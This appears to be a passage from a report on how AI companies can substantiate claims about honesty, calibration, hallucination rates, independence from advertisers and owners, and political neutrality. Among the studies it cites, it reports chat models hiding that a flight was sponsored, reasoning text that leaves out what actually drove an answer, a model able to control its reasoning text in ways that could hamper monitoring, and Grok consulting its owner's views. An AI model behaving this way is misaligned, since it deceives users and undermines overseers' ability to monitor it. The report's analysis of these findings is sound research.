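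Ren and colleagues acknowledge the dispute and use a working definition of a belief as the answer a model gives without pressure, provided it is consistent with the model's answers to related questions. They offer some evidence that this definition picks out something real. Larger models pass the consistency checks more often. The researchers also asked GPT-4o, outside the role it had played in the test, whether its answers there had been truthful, and its replies matched the test's results in 83.6 percent of cases. This second finding is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model can recognize afterwards that a statement is false without having represented it as false when it wrote it.

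Even if models do have beliefs, MASK can detect a lie only if the model answers differently when it is not under pressure, so the test is poor at detecting a falsehood that a developer has trained in thoroughly. Suppose a company trained its assistant to say in every setting that the company's own product was safe. Its answers with and without pressure would match, and the test would rate the model honest, even if it had learned about the product's dangers elsewhere.

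An advertiser can avoid most of the philosophical questions about honesty by describing how the product behaves, with a claim such as "In tests, it rarely contradicted its own answers when we pressed it to." Regulators could check that claim without deciding whether software has beliefs. If the company calls the product "honest" instead, it has to support every reasonable meaning of the word, as IntelliVision had to with "bias".

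### Measuring stated confidence

Calibration is easier to define than honesty because it needs no theory of belief. A tester collects many answers, along with the model's stated confidence in each, and compares that confidence with how often the answers are right. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, each with a stated confidence of 90 percent. If 70 are right, its calibration error is 20 percentage points.

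Real assistants state many levels of confidence, so testers sort the answers into bins, such as 80 to 90 percent, and find the gap in each. xAI uses ten bins and takes the root mean square of the gaps:

calibration error = √( Σ (n_b / N) × (confidence_b − accuracy_b)² )

Here n_b is the number of answers in a bin, N is the total number of answers, and the other terms are the average confidence and the share of right answers in that bin. Squaring the gap between confidence and accuracy makes large gaps count for more.

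The Brier score avoids bins. For each answer, take the stated confidence p, subtract 1 if the answer was right or 0 if it was wrong, and square the result. The score is the average over all answers, and lower is better. For the assistant that was 90 percent sure:

(70 × 0.1² + 30 × 0.9²) / 100 = (0.7 + 24.3) / 100 = 0.25

If it had said 70 percent each time, the score would have been:

(70 × 0.3² + 30 × 0.7²) / 100 = (6.3 + 14.7) / 100 = 0.21

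For an assistant that always states the same confidence p and is right a share q of the time, the Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first part is the penalty for bad calibration, here 0.2² = 0.04, and is zero when the stated confidence is accurate. The second part, 0.21, depends only on how often the assistant is right. An assistant therefore can't expect to improve its score by overstating or understating its confidence. But a company can improve the score just by making the model more knowledgeable, so a better score does not by itself support the claim that an assistant "knows what it doesn't know".

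Perfect calibration alone doesn't show that an assistant's stated confidence is useful. An assistant that says "70 percent" about every answer, and is right 70 percent of the time, has no calibration error, but its users can't tell which answers to distrust. Suppose a second assistant also gets 70 answers in 100 right, but says "90 percent" about 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and "50 percent" about the other 50, of which 25 are right. It is just as well calibrated, and its users know which half to check. Its Brier score is 0.17 instead of 0.21 (lower is better), so an advertiser should report both calibration error and the Brier score.

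xAI reports a calibration error of 0.19 for Grok 4.20, down from 0.58 for Grok 4, on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions on which leading models had done badly. The improvement is large, but the setting matters. In the version of Grok 4.20 that uses several cooperating agents, the error was 0.26. Nor do exam questions have much in common with a request for advice on a lease. An average can also hide trouble in one subject: if an assistant is 80 percent sure of 50 medical answers and 50 history answers, and gets 30 of the medical ones and all of the history ones right, it looks perfectly calibrated overall while being badly overconfident about medicine.

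Calibration is even harder to test on open-ended work, because there may be no answer key. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2 after expert teams had used it on difficult biology projects. Anthropic found the model highly capable of reviewing literature but "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty", since it overestimated the novelty of minor variations on existing work, which a trivia test would not have revealed.

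Most assistants also express doubt in words rather than percentages, and companies' advertising reflects this. Anthropic, for instance, relayed testers' comments that Opus 4.8 was more likely to flag uncertainties. A model could do so by hedging everything, so the claim should be backed by separate error rates for flagged and unflagged answers. Suppose an assistant gets 120 of 1,000 answers wrong and flags 200 as doubtful. If 80 of the errors are among the flagged answers, those are wrong 40 percent of the time and the rest only 5 percent, so the warnings are useful. If only 24 are, both groups are wrong 12 percent of the time, and the warnings don't help users identify wrong answers.

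### What a "hallucination rate" counts

An assistant can also decline to answer when it is unsure, and AA-Omniscience scores that above a wrong answer. Artificial Analysis used an AI agent to generate the test's 6,000 questions, which cover six broad fields, from academic and industry sources. Models answer from memory, without searching the web. The main index adds points for right answers, subtracts points for wrong ones and gives zero for refusals, on a scale from −100 to 100. Only four of 40 models scored above zero when the test appeared in late 2025, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

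The firm's separate "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly. Despite what the name may suggest, a rate of 50 percent means that the model gave wrong answers to half of the questions it did not answer correctly, not that half of all its answers were false.

In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), Artificial Analysis put the rate at 50 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon. In November it reported 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. "Effort" is a setting that controls how much a model reasons before answering, and a figure for one setting may not hold for another.

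A low hallucination rate can come from knowing a lot or from often declining to answer. In an earlier autumn ranking, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1 percent, in MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that would be a poor choice as an expert. Claude Fable 5.1 at maximum effort had the highest accuracy, 67 percent, and scored 43 on the index. Those two figures imply that about 24 percent of its answers were wrong. Since it failed to answer 33 percent of the questions correctly, its hallucination rate would be roughly 24/33, or 73 percent. Its predecessor, Claude Fable 5, showed the same pattern. DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* reports that it came first in accuracy and on the index but fifteenth at avoiding hallucinations.

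Two invented systems, each given 1,000 questions, show how much an advertiser can gain by choosing the denominator.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 800 | 400 |
| Wrong | 100 | 60 |
| Declined | 100 | 540 |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 50% | 10% |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 10% | 6% |
| Wrong, as a share of answers given | 11% | 13% |

System B's maker could advertise "one fifth of the hallucination rate", although B's users get wrong answers a little more than half as often as A's users do. System A's maker could reply that its answers are more likely to be right, and the last row would support it. Both statements would be accurate, but most buyers would assume they describe the same thing.

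Which system is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose each right answer adds 1 point, each wrong one subtracts k points, and a refusal scores 0. A scores 800 − 100k and B scores 400 − 60k, so B scores higher only if k is greater than 10. A is plainly better for trivia and recipes. For drug doses, a wrong answer could easily be more than ten times as bad as a right one is good, so B, the more cautious system, may be the better purchase.

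Test conditions also affect the results. SpaceXAI reports a "hallucination rate" of 1.7 percent for Grok 4.6, on an internal test that checks each reply to an information-seeking question for unsupported claims. Artificial Analysis measures something different, so the two companies' figures should not be compared directly. Even the same test can yield different numbers. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 a net score equivalent to 57 on the public part of AA-Omniscience, while Artificial Analysis gave Fable 5.1 a 43. Fable 5.1 is the same underlying model with stricter safeguards, which sometimes pass a question to a weaker model. Whichever version a company tests, it should state the denominator it used, as Pieces Technologies now has to for its hospital summaries.

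### Outsiders test the legal research tools

Lawyers were among the first customers to get a definite promise about hallucinations. After several lawyers filed briefs citing cases ChatGPT had invented, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters sold AI research tools that draw on their own databases of real cases, and advertised them as free or nearly free of hallucinations. In 2024, a Stanford-led team under Varun Magesh tested the claim with just over 200 legal questions fixed in advance. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong about the law or cited a source that did not support it.

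By that standard, Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about 17 percent of the questions, and Thomson Reuters' Westlaw tool on about 33 percent. GPT-4, a general model without the databases, hallucinated on about 43 percent. The databases helped, but much less than the advertising had suggested.

LexisNexis defended its "hallucination-free" promise by saying it meant that the cases its tool cited and linked to were real. They may well have been, but customers can read the term differently from the advertiser. A lawyer who cites a real case for a point it doesn't support is still in trouble with the judge.

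The denominator matters here too. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI had the same 17 percent hallucination rate, but Lexis+ AI answered about 65 percent of the questions accurately and completely, while Ask Practical Law AI did so for only about 20 percent because it often failed to give a full answer. Under Artificial Analysis's formula, Lexis+ AI's rate would be about 49 percent and Ask Practical Law AI's about 21 percent, so the tool that answered far fewer questions would look more than twice as good.

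The team also had trouble getting access to the products. At first, the only Thomson Reuters tool it tested was the Practical Law one, because it could not get the Westlaw one. The company provided access to the Westlaw tool only after criticizing that choice. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI found that ChatGPT and three specialist products outscored a group of lawyers on about 200 research questions, but neither LexisNexis nor Thomson Reuters took part. The result is encouraging for AI legal research in general but offers little evidence about whether the tools in the Stanford study have improved. That study's 2024 figures are too old to describe the products on sale now.

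### Displayed reasoning

Many assistants write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and their makers show it to users as a reason for trust. A company that says "see how it thinks" implies that the displayed text led to the answer. If it reliably did, the text would also be strong evidence of honesty, because a reader could catch cases where the answer contradicted the reasoning, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1 and the moon landing.

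To test whether a model's stated reasoning reflects what influenced its answer, researchers usually add a known influence to the prompt and check whether the reasoning mentions it. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only about 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 about 39 percent.

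These are old models, and a company would have to repeat the experiment on its own models. It would also have to allow for answers that change by chance. If 200 answers change when a hint is added, but 20 would have changed anyway on a second attempt, the hint caused only about 180 of the changes. Another test is to edit the reasoning itself, for example by inserting a mistake halfway through. If the final answer stays the same, the text after that point probably had little effect on it.

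Comparing the reasoning with the answer is easier, but it supports a weaker claim. Anthropic's audit measures "unfaithful thinking", meaning behavior in the reasoning text that would surprise someone who had read only the answer. On this measure, Mythos 5.1 was slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 and better than Mythos 5. A low score shows that the reasoning and the answer are consistent, but both could still leave out the real cause of the answer, as in the hint experiments.

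Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at controlling the content of its reasoning text, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Reasoning that looks candid is therefore weaker evidence than it would be from a model without this ability, although having the ability doesn't prove that a model uses it in ordinary use. A company also needs fresh tests for each model, because this ability can differ between models.

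The tests must cover the text that customers see. Some products show a summary instead of the full reasoning, and the model that writes the summary can omit an awkward detail even when the full reasoning is faithful. Tests of the full reasoning would then support only claims about text that customers never read. A company that has run none of these experiments could still truthfully say that its assistant "shows the notes it writes before answering", which is a much weaker claim than saying that it shows its thinking.

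## Claims that answers are independent of advertisers, owners and politics

An assistant could pass every test of honesty and calibration and still favor whoever pays its maker. If a user asks for a hotel in Lisbon, there may be ten good answers, and the assistant could pick one because that hotel paid its maker, yet say only true things about it. The invented advertisement doesn't mention advertisers, but a buyer who learned that hotels were paying for recommendations would be unlikely to agree that the assistant "tells you the truth".

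A company can support a claim of independence with facts about its structure, such as who pays it and who can change the system, or with tests of the assistant's behavior. A careful buyer would want both, because structural facts show which pressures exist but not whether they affect the answers. Tests can detect an effect, but only the kind the testers look for, in the version they test.

### Rules for financial advisers and rankings

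Regulators faced a similar problem with financial advice. A client can't tell whether an adviser chose a fund for its merits or for the commission it pays, and the adviser may not know either.

Section 923A of Australia's *Corporations Act 2001* (published on the legal database AustLII) forbids financial service providers from calling their services "independent", "impartial" or "unbiased" unless they meet certain conditions. Neither they nor their employers may take commissions (unless passed on in full to clients), pay that depends on how much business they send to a product's issuer, or other benefits from issuers that could reasonably be expected to influence them. Providers must also be free of restrictions on the products they recommend and of conflicts of interest arising from ties to issuers.

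An adviser who takes commissions breaks the law by using the word, even if they would have recommended the same funds without the commissions, so a prosecutor does not have to prove that a commission changed anyone's advice. Advisers who rely on the exception must point to evidence that they meet its conditions.

The conditions for using the word "independent" also apply to synonyms. In 2016 the regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), acted against three firms for improperly claiming to be independent, according to ifa's *Advisers warned about calling themselves 'independent'* (2016). ASIC later published its position that "independently owned" and "non-aligned" were subject to the same conditions, and ifa reported that firms would have six months to remove the phrases.

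The European Union's investment directive, MiFID II, has attached conditions to "independent" advice since 2018. A firm that uses the word must assess a sufficiently wide and varied range of products, including products from companies with no close links to it. It may not keep commissions or other benefits from third parties, apart from minor non-monetary ones. The UK has similar conditions and calls advice that does not meet them "restricted". A shopping assistant that considered only the stores connected to its own checkout would fail a similar range requirement, even if no store had paid for a recommendation.

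The United States has no comparable list for product rankings, but the FTC reached a similar result in its case against LendEDU, a website that compared financial products. The FTC alleged that LendEDU sold higher rankings and ratings while claiming that advertisers' payments did not affect its information. LendEDU settled in 2020 and agreed to pay $350,000. The alleged sales were enough to contradict the claim, so the FTC did not have to establish what the site's editors believed about the loans. In the S&P case, by contrast, the government set out to prove that S&P had lied about its objectivity.

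Conditions like these are easier to check than motives, but they are crude. They bar some advisers whose advice is sound, and an adviser with no ties can still be lazy or prejudiced.

### OpenAI and its advertisers

OpenAI has made its promise about ads in several forms, some much broader than others. The Hans India's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads on ChatGPT, Promises Answers Will Stay Independent* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying "we will not accept money to influence the answer ChatGPT gives you". An auditor could largely check that against contracts and accounts. The statement that ads "do not influence" answers is broader, because it would be false if ads affected answers even though nobody had paid for that effect. OpenAI also promises that answers remain "independent and unbiased", which are two of the three words that Australia restricts under section 923A, though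 only in financial services. An Australian financial adviser who took advertising money from the companies whose funds they discussed would have difficulty using either word.

Some facts about the system support OpenAI's claim of independence. Ads are labeled and appear separately from the answers, and subscribers to the Plus, Pro and business plans don't see them. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, report that advertisers pay for views or clicks through an auction weighted by relevance. As of May 2026, they knew of no company that had disclosed an open auction for placing sponsored content inside generated answers. Microsoft's Copilot separates ads from answers less clearly, because an "ad voice" introduces each ad by explaining how it relates to the conversation.

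In an outside study, Emma Lurie and colleagues created 91 simulated ChatGPT accounts and collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers. According to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, they confirmed that the ads were clearly separate from the answers, and found that accounts simulating lower-income users were more likely to get ads. Neither finding establishes whether advertising affected the wording of the answers.

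OpenAI's promise also allows advertisers to influence which ads appear by supplying "context hints" that help the system match an ad to a conversation. In simulations, *CHO-Bench* (2026) found that adding such hints raised an ad's position by about 0.6 to 1.2 places on average. The ad that the system ranks as most relevant may therefore rank first partly because of a well-written hint.

The main argument against OpenAI's claim is that advertising changes the developer's incentives. *Advertising Will Change AI*, dfewer's post for the Canadian internet-law clinic CIPPIC, argues that advertisers become a second customer and that the developer will start to serve their needs instead of users'. OpenAI reported that ads had reached an annualized revenue of $1 billion by the end of August 2026, according to *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026). In February, OpenAI said that ads could not appear near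 sensitive topics such as health. By August it was accepting some health and finance advertisers and had changed its rules four times since March, as Southern (2026) reported in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*. In October it was testing display ads, according to Bonifacic (2026) in *OpenAI is testing more ads in ChatGPT*. None of this shows that ads have influenced an answer, but with changes this frequent, a description of the system can soon go out of date.

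OpenAI replies that it optimizes answers for what is most helpful to the user. Its January announcement also said it does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT. OpenAI could make both statements easier to check by documenting that the model receives no information about advertisers while it writes, and that the advertising staff have no say over training data or reward signals.

### Anthropic's ad-free promise

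The claim "Claude will remain ad-free" is easier to check, since a single sponsored link would disprove it. Anthropic argues that even ads kept separate from the answers would give it a reason to maximize the time people spend with Claude, when the most useful conversation may be a short one. In its example, a user mentions trouble sleeping, and an assistant that depends on ads has a reason to look for something to sell as well as for the cause of the insomnia.

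Anthropic goes too far when it adds that, for requests such as comparing mortgage rates, "Claude's only incentive is to give a helpful answer". A subscription business also profits when customers keep using its product. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and people ask Claude about both companies' products. The ad-free promise does not cover those ties, whether or not they affect Claude's answers. Under a rule like Australia's, Anthropic would have to consider them before calling Claude "independent".

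Sponsored material can also reach an ad-free assistant through other companies' tools. Users can connect such tools to Claude, and *Ads for Agents* (2026) studies tools that place advertising in the material a model reads. Anthropic says users, not advertisers, should initiate any dealings with third parties, but a user who connects a travel tool has not necessarily agreed to its ads.

The company has also reserved the right to revisit the policy, and it promises to be transparent about its reasons if it does. The claim therefore describes the current product and is not a permanent guarantee.

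### Grok and its owner

Elon Musk described Grok 4 as a "maximally truth-seeking AI" in July 2025. That same week, after an earlier version of Grok had praised Hitler, his company said in a statement quoted by CBS News that "xAI is training only truth-seeking". A reasonable buyer would not expect a truth-seeking assistant to consult its owner's opinions first, even though neither statement mentions independence.

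Scientific American reported that Grok 4 often searched for Elon Musk's posts and for articles about him when asked about abortion, US immigration law or the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Its displayed reasoning included the words "considering Elon Musk's views", and TechCrunch reproduced the behavior on several controversial topics, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025).

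Grok's system prompt did not mention Musk, and it included an instruction to seek sources representing all stakeholders. The programmer Simon Willison suggested that Grok used Musk's views as a guide to its own answers because it could identify xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner. The Decoder found that Grok gave a more detailed answer, with a range of sources, when a question began "Who should one" instead of "Who do you". xAI soon said that Grok 4 no longer searched for Musk's views.

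Grok 3's system prompt had earlier included an instruction not to mention Musk or Donald Trump in connection with misinformation. Anyone who read the prompt could have found it, but a tester who never asked about misinformation would have missed it. Grok 4's problem could not be found by reading its system prompt, though a few controversial questions exposed it. These two cases are probably the best argument for requiring both system prompts and test results as evidence.

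Testers can't randomly assign xAI a new owner, but they could tell its model in some conversations that another company built it, and compare its answers on subjects where Musk has taken a public position. They could also ask about the same business decision twice, attributing it once to Musk and once to another executive.

### Testing with randomly assigned sponsors

Qiu and Mei define commercial influence as a difference between two probabilities:

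influence = P(product recommended, with the commercial intervention) − P(product recommended, without it)

Testers can estimate both by asking the same questions with and without a sponsor. They should assign sponsors at random because popular brands may advertise more and also earn more recommendations on merit. Simply comparing advertisers with other companies would not separate the effect of sponsorship from that of merit.

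*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models as booking assistants. The system prompt encouraged but did not require each model to favor sponsoring airlines, which the researchers chose at random for each trial. In one experiment, the model had to recommend either a sponsored flight or a comparable one that cost little more than half as much. In another, the user asked to book the cheaper airline, and the researchers recorded whether the model brought up the sponsored flight anyway and, if so, whether it hid the sponsorship.

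| Model | Recommended the expensive sponsored flight | Hid the sponsorship after raising the sponsored flight unasked |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | about 37% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | about 70% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 98% |

Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. On average they did so for 64 percent of users who seemed well off and 49 percent of those who seemed poor. The researchers found no false statements about the flights, so a test for lies alone would have found nothing wrong.

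GPT-5.1 often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90 percent of the time even when it was instructed to serve only the customer. A company that cited such an instruction as evidence of independence would mislead people about how its system behaves, even if the instruction was real.

The experiment measures how readily commercial pressure changes a model's answers. The results do not contradict OpenAI's claim about ChatGPT, because the researchers told the models who the sponsors were and OpenAI may not tell its model this. They are more relevant to a travel company that puts a sponsored assistant on its own website, and they show that Anthropic's promise about its own app is weak evidence of how Claude behaves in another company's app.

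Small decisions about scoring can also change the result. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments on 12 models. Its first version put the rate of sponsored recommendations at 4.7 percent, because some judge models used up their length limit before giving a verdict. After the researchers fixed this and other faults, the average for the ten open models was 46.9 percent. It fell to 1.0 percent when the user first asked for a neutral comparison table. A company could therefore get a nearly perfect score by testing only users who ask for tables.

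Testing OpenAI's actual claim would require the live product and probably OpenAI's help. An auditor could draw up pairs of similar products, toss a coin to decide which one to advertise for a month, then ask ChatGPT for recommendations. The auditor should repeat each question and use ordinary consumer accounts. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) examined 1,536 answers from popular chatbots and found that the recommended products often changed when the researchers asked again. On average, ChatGPT's app and its developer interface shared only 12 percent of the websites they displayed as sources.

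Suppose the advertised products appear in 22 percent of 2,000 answers and the others in 20 percent of another 2,000. If the answers are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.22 × 0.78 / 2000 + 0.20 × 0.80 / 2000) ≈ 0.013

The 95 percent interval runs from about −0.5 to 4.5 percentage points, so the auditor could not rule out either zero influence or an influence that would be worth a great deal to an advertiser. Narrowing the margin of error to half a point either way would take about 50,000 answers per group. No test can prove that the influence is exactly zero, but if the larger test found a difference close to zero, the company could safely claim that advertising changed its recommendations "by less than one percentage point in tests".

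This design would still miss some kinds of influence. If OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to turn conversations toward shopping in general, both products in each pair would benefit equally. OpenAI lets free users turn ads off in exchange for fewer daily messages, so an outsider could compare accounts with and without ads. But if the same model served both, the comparison would not reveal influence that came from training. Detecting that would require internal evidence of what OpenAI rewarded during training.

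### Political balance

Political neutrality has also become a selling point, partly because US federal purchasing rules now address it. In late 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a method for measuring neutrality by changing the political slant of a request and comparing the answers.

OpenAI's October 2025 test of political bias has about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic comes in five versions, from a charged liberal question through a neutral one to a charged conservative one. A model judge checks the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, expressing political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30 percent less bias than their predecessors, and that charged liberal prompts biased answers more than charged conservative ones did.

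OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. That total includes responses unrelated to politics, such as recipes and computer code. If one response in a hundred concerned politics, the estimate would be consistent with signs of bias in up to 1 percent of political responses.

Anthropic's Paired Prompts test, from November 2025, has 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. One prompt might ask for an argument for the Democrats' health policy and the other for the Republicans'. A Claude model compares the two answers for depth, engagement and quality. Gemini 2.5 Pro got an even-handedness score of 97 percent, Grok 4 got 96, Claude Opus 4.1 got 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 94, GPT-5 got 89 and Llama 4 got 66. Anthropic also counted refusals and how often answers acknowledged opposing views, because a model that declined both requests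 would otherwise look perfectly fair. All these models now have successors, so the scores can't support claims about current products.

Grok 4 got its high score only four months after it had been looking up Musk's opinions. xAI had changed the model by then, but the test compares left with right and does not measure deference to an owner. Such a score would therefore not substantiate a company's advertising claim that its assistant is "independent".

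Critics can also object that a model can treat two sides equally and still be inaccurate. If one user asks for the case that vaccines cause autism and another asks for the case that they don't, two equally confident essays would be balanced, but the first would be badly wrong. A model that answered both users accurately might score lower for treating them differently.

The objection is weaker for questions of value, such as how to weigh liberty against equality, which have no answer key and for which equal treatment is a sensible goal. But many political questions mix values with facts. The minimum wage, for example, raises a partly moral question about fairness and an empirical one about employment. Someone has to decide which parts of a topic are open to dispute, and that decision can introduce the bias the test is meant to measure. A company that advertises an "unbiased" assistant should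 therefore publish the test's topics and run a separate accuracy test on the factual ones, including facts each side finds unwelcome.

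## US federal policy on undisclosed steering of AI answers

Most of the FTC's AI cases have begun with a company's claims about its product. On July 1, 2026, the agency proposed that a company may also be deceiving users if it secretly steers an assistant's answers toward an aim they don't expect, even if it never expressly promised not to. The FTC was mainly concerned with political slant, but its reasoning might also cover an assistant trained to please users.

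### Executive Order 14365

The proposal grew out of a campaign against state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a White House plan to stop states from enforcing such laws for ten years. An attempt to put the plan into a defense bill also failed (Moriarty 2026, *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, Tech Policy Press). President Trump then issued Executive Order 14365 in December 2025, which set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and called for federal legislation to override them. The order also gave the FTC 90 days to explain when the federal ban on deception overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs of AI models".

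The FTC missed the deadline by almost four months. The FTC (2026) announced its proposal after a 2–0 vote and took comments until July 31. At the end of August, the Federal Register still listed the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as proposed. The FTC does not appear to have issued a final or revised version by early December, or to have relied on the statement in a case.

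Even a final policy statement would create no new legal obligations by itself (Frankfurt Kurnit, *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement*, 2026), so the FTC would still have to prove deception in each case. Earlier policy statements summarized law that courts and the Commission had already settled. In a March letter, the think tank TechFreedom (2026) observed that none of the FTC's consumer cases about AI appeared to have reached a ruling on the merits, which left little settled law to summarize.

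### What the FTC thinks users expect

The FTC cites marketing slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner" and "Like an expert in your pocket" to argue that AI companies have told people, openly or by implication, that their systems aim for the best output that technology and resources allow. It reasons that users therefore expect answers that serve their own objectives. In a passage that TechFreedom quotes, the FTC treats truth and accuracy as implicit objectives of many requests. On this view, a company misleads its users if it pursues a different objective without telling them. One of the FTC's examples is a developer that secretly trains a model to distort factual answers in order to correct "historical injustices".

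The FTC accepts that AI systems serve several goals at once and that users often expect this. Blocking illegal content and preventing cyberattacks raise no problem, according to Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026). The company's motive for steering answers is irrelevant. According to an analysis from Stanford Law School, the result would be the same whether the company wanted to make a profit, shape public opinion or comply with a state law.

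The FTC does not consider hallucinations deceptive in themselves if they result from the limits of the technology, but a company could still break the law by understating how often its system makes mistakes. Pieces Technologies' claimed hallucination rate, for example, could be challenged on that basis.

A company can avoid liability by telling users what else its system is designed to do. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy* (2026), the company could not bury this disclosure in the terms of service, and the disclosure would have to plainly dispel the idea that the system is designed to give the most accurate answer. The more the other aim conflicts with what users expect, the more prominent and persistent the disclosure must be.

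This reasoning has considerable merit. A developer knows what it rewarded in training and its customers do not, so requiring the developer to disclose it puts the burden on the party with the information. Even Sayyed (2026), a severe critic, accepts much of this reasoning. In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, he agrees that motive is irrelevant and that fine print cannot correct a misleading impression. He also wants the FTC to keep and expand its distinction between deliberate steering and technical failure.

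The theory also applies beyond politics. Moriarty notes that users might reasonably expect product recommendations to serve their interests, not those of paying partners. If so, a company that let hotels pay to appear in its assistant's answers would have to disclose this prominently, even if it had never claimed the assistant was independent.

The weakest step in the FTC's argument is inferring a promise about training from slogans. Sayyed considers most of the quoted slogans puffery and argues that the FTC would need surveys or copy tests for each company to show that buyers understood them as the FTC does. The FTC instead cites a report that, more than 90 percent of the time, people accept AI answers without checking them. This shows that people rely on the answers, but not what they believe about how the company trained the system. Someone who never checks the answers might still expect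 the system to balance accuracy against safety and tone.

In a joint comment, the advocacy groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026) add that the FTC's own footnotes are evidence against a single industry-wide promise. The footnotes quote xAI advertising "unfiltered answers" and Anthropic advertising a model trained to be safe, accurate and secure. Buyers who compare those pitches have some reason to think the companies have different aims.

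Without an implied promise, the FTC could base a deception claim only on the company's silence, a basis it has rejected before. In a case about International Harvester tractors that could spray hot fuel, agency staff argued that selling a tractor implied a basic level of safety. The Commission replied that treating pure omissions as deceptive would expand the concept of deception "virtually without limits". It instead used its separate power over unfair practices, which requires proof of substantial injury. The FTC takes no position on unfairness in the AI proposal.

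### Colorado's law

The FTC's announcement named Colorado as a state whose law appears to make companies alter their models' answers. The state's original AI law, SB 24-205, required measures against algorithmic discrimination. In May 2026, weeks before that law was due to take effect, Colorado replaced it with SB 26-189. *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) describes the new law as lighter and focused on disclosure. From January 2027, it will cover automated systems that materially influence decisions about jobs, housing, loans and similar matters. Developers will have to supply documentation, and businesses that use their systems will have to notify the people affected.

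The FTC argues that a company might respond to such a law by sacrificing accuracy for "equity" and hiding this from customers. A state law that required a company to deceive its customers would conflict with the federal ban on deception, so federal law would override, or "preempt", it.

A conflict between state AI laws and the FTC Act is difficult to find. The International Center for Law & Economics shares the FTC's wish for uniform national rules but knows of no state AI law that prevents a company from obeying both that law and the FTC Act. For contrast, it cites *PLIVA v. Mensing*, a Supreme Court case in which state law required generic drug manufacturers to change their warning labels and federal law forbade them to do so alone. An AI company subject to Colorado's law could adjust its system and tell customers that it had done so. Sayyed points out that the FTC's own disclosure standard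 makes this possible.

Federal law can also override a state law that obstructs its purposes, a doctrine called obstacle preemption. The FTC relies on *Schneidewind v. ANR Pipeline*, in which the Supreme Court struck down a Michigan law on the financing of gas pipelines. But in that case Congress had given a federal agency comprehensive control over interstate gas rates and facilities, whereas the FTC Act has long coexisted with state consumer laws. Moriarty notes that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, called obstacle preemption "an incoherent doctrine" when he was Virginia's solicitor general. Moriarty also reads the proposal as a retreat, since the FTC claims only that state law yields "to the extent it conflicts" with federal law. An AI company would be unwise to rely on the proposal for protection from state regulators.

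### Judging claims and judging answers

The joint comment argues that the FTC's proposal violates the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to penalize or compel speech. Developers make choices at every stage of training, so there is no unaltered, purely factual model that the FTC could tell them to return to. The comment likens those choices to editing, which the Supreme Court protected in a 2024 case about social media companies selecting and arranging other people's posts. It compares the proposal to an agency announcing that newspapers have implied they aim at the truth, so any paper with an undisclosed ideology must change its editing or carry a permanent disclaimer.

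ICLE reaches a similar conclusion about the answers themselves. It cites *United States v. Alvarez*, in which the Supreme Court refused to recognize a general exception for false speech, even though the defendant had falsely claimed to hold the Medal of Honor. The Cato Institute also objects to the FTC becoming an arbiter of truth. The Supreme Court has not decided whether training an AI model counts as protected editing, and Sayyed notes that some justices have treated the question as open.

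Moriarty thinks the legal analysis is much narrower than the surrounding rhetoric. As he reads it, the FTC would police statements about AI models, not statements by them. A company could give its chatbot a liberal slant if it did not state or imply otherwise. This answers part of the free-speech objection. But if the FTC presumes that every AI company has implied its model has no slant, a slanted model still creates liability, and the company must either change the model or publish a disclaimer about its own values.

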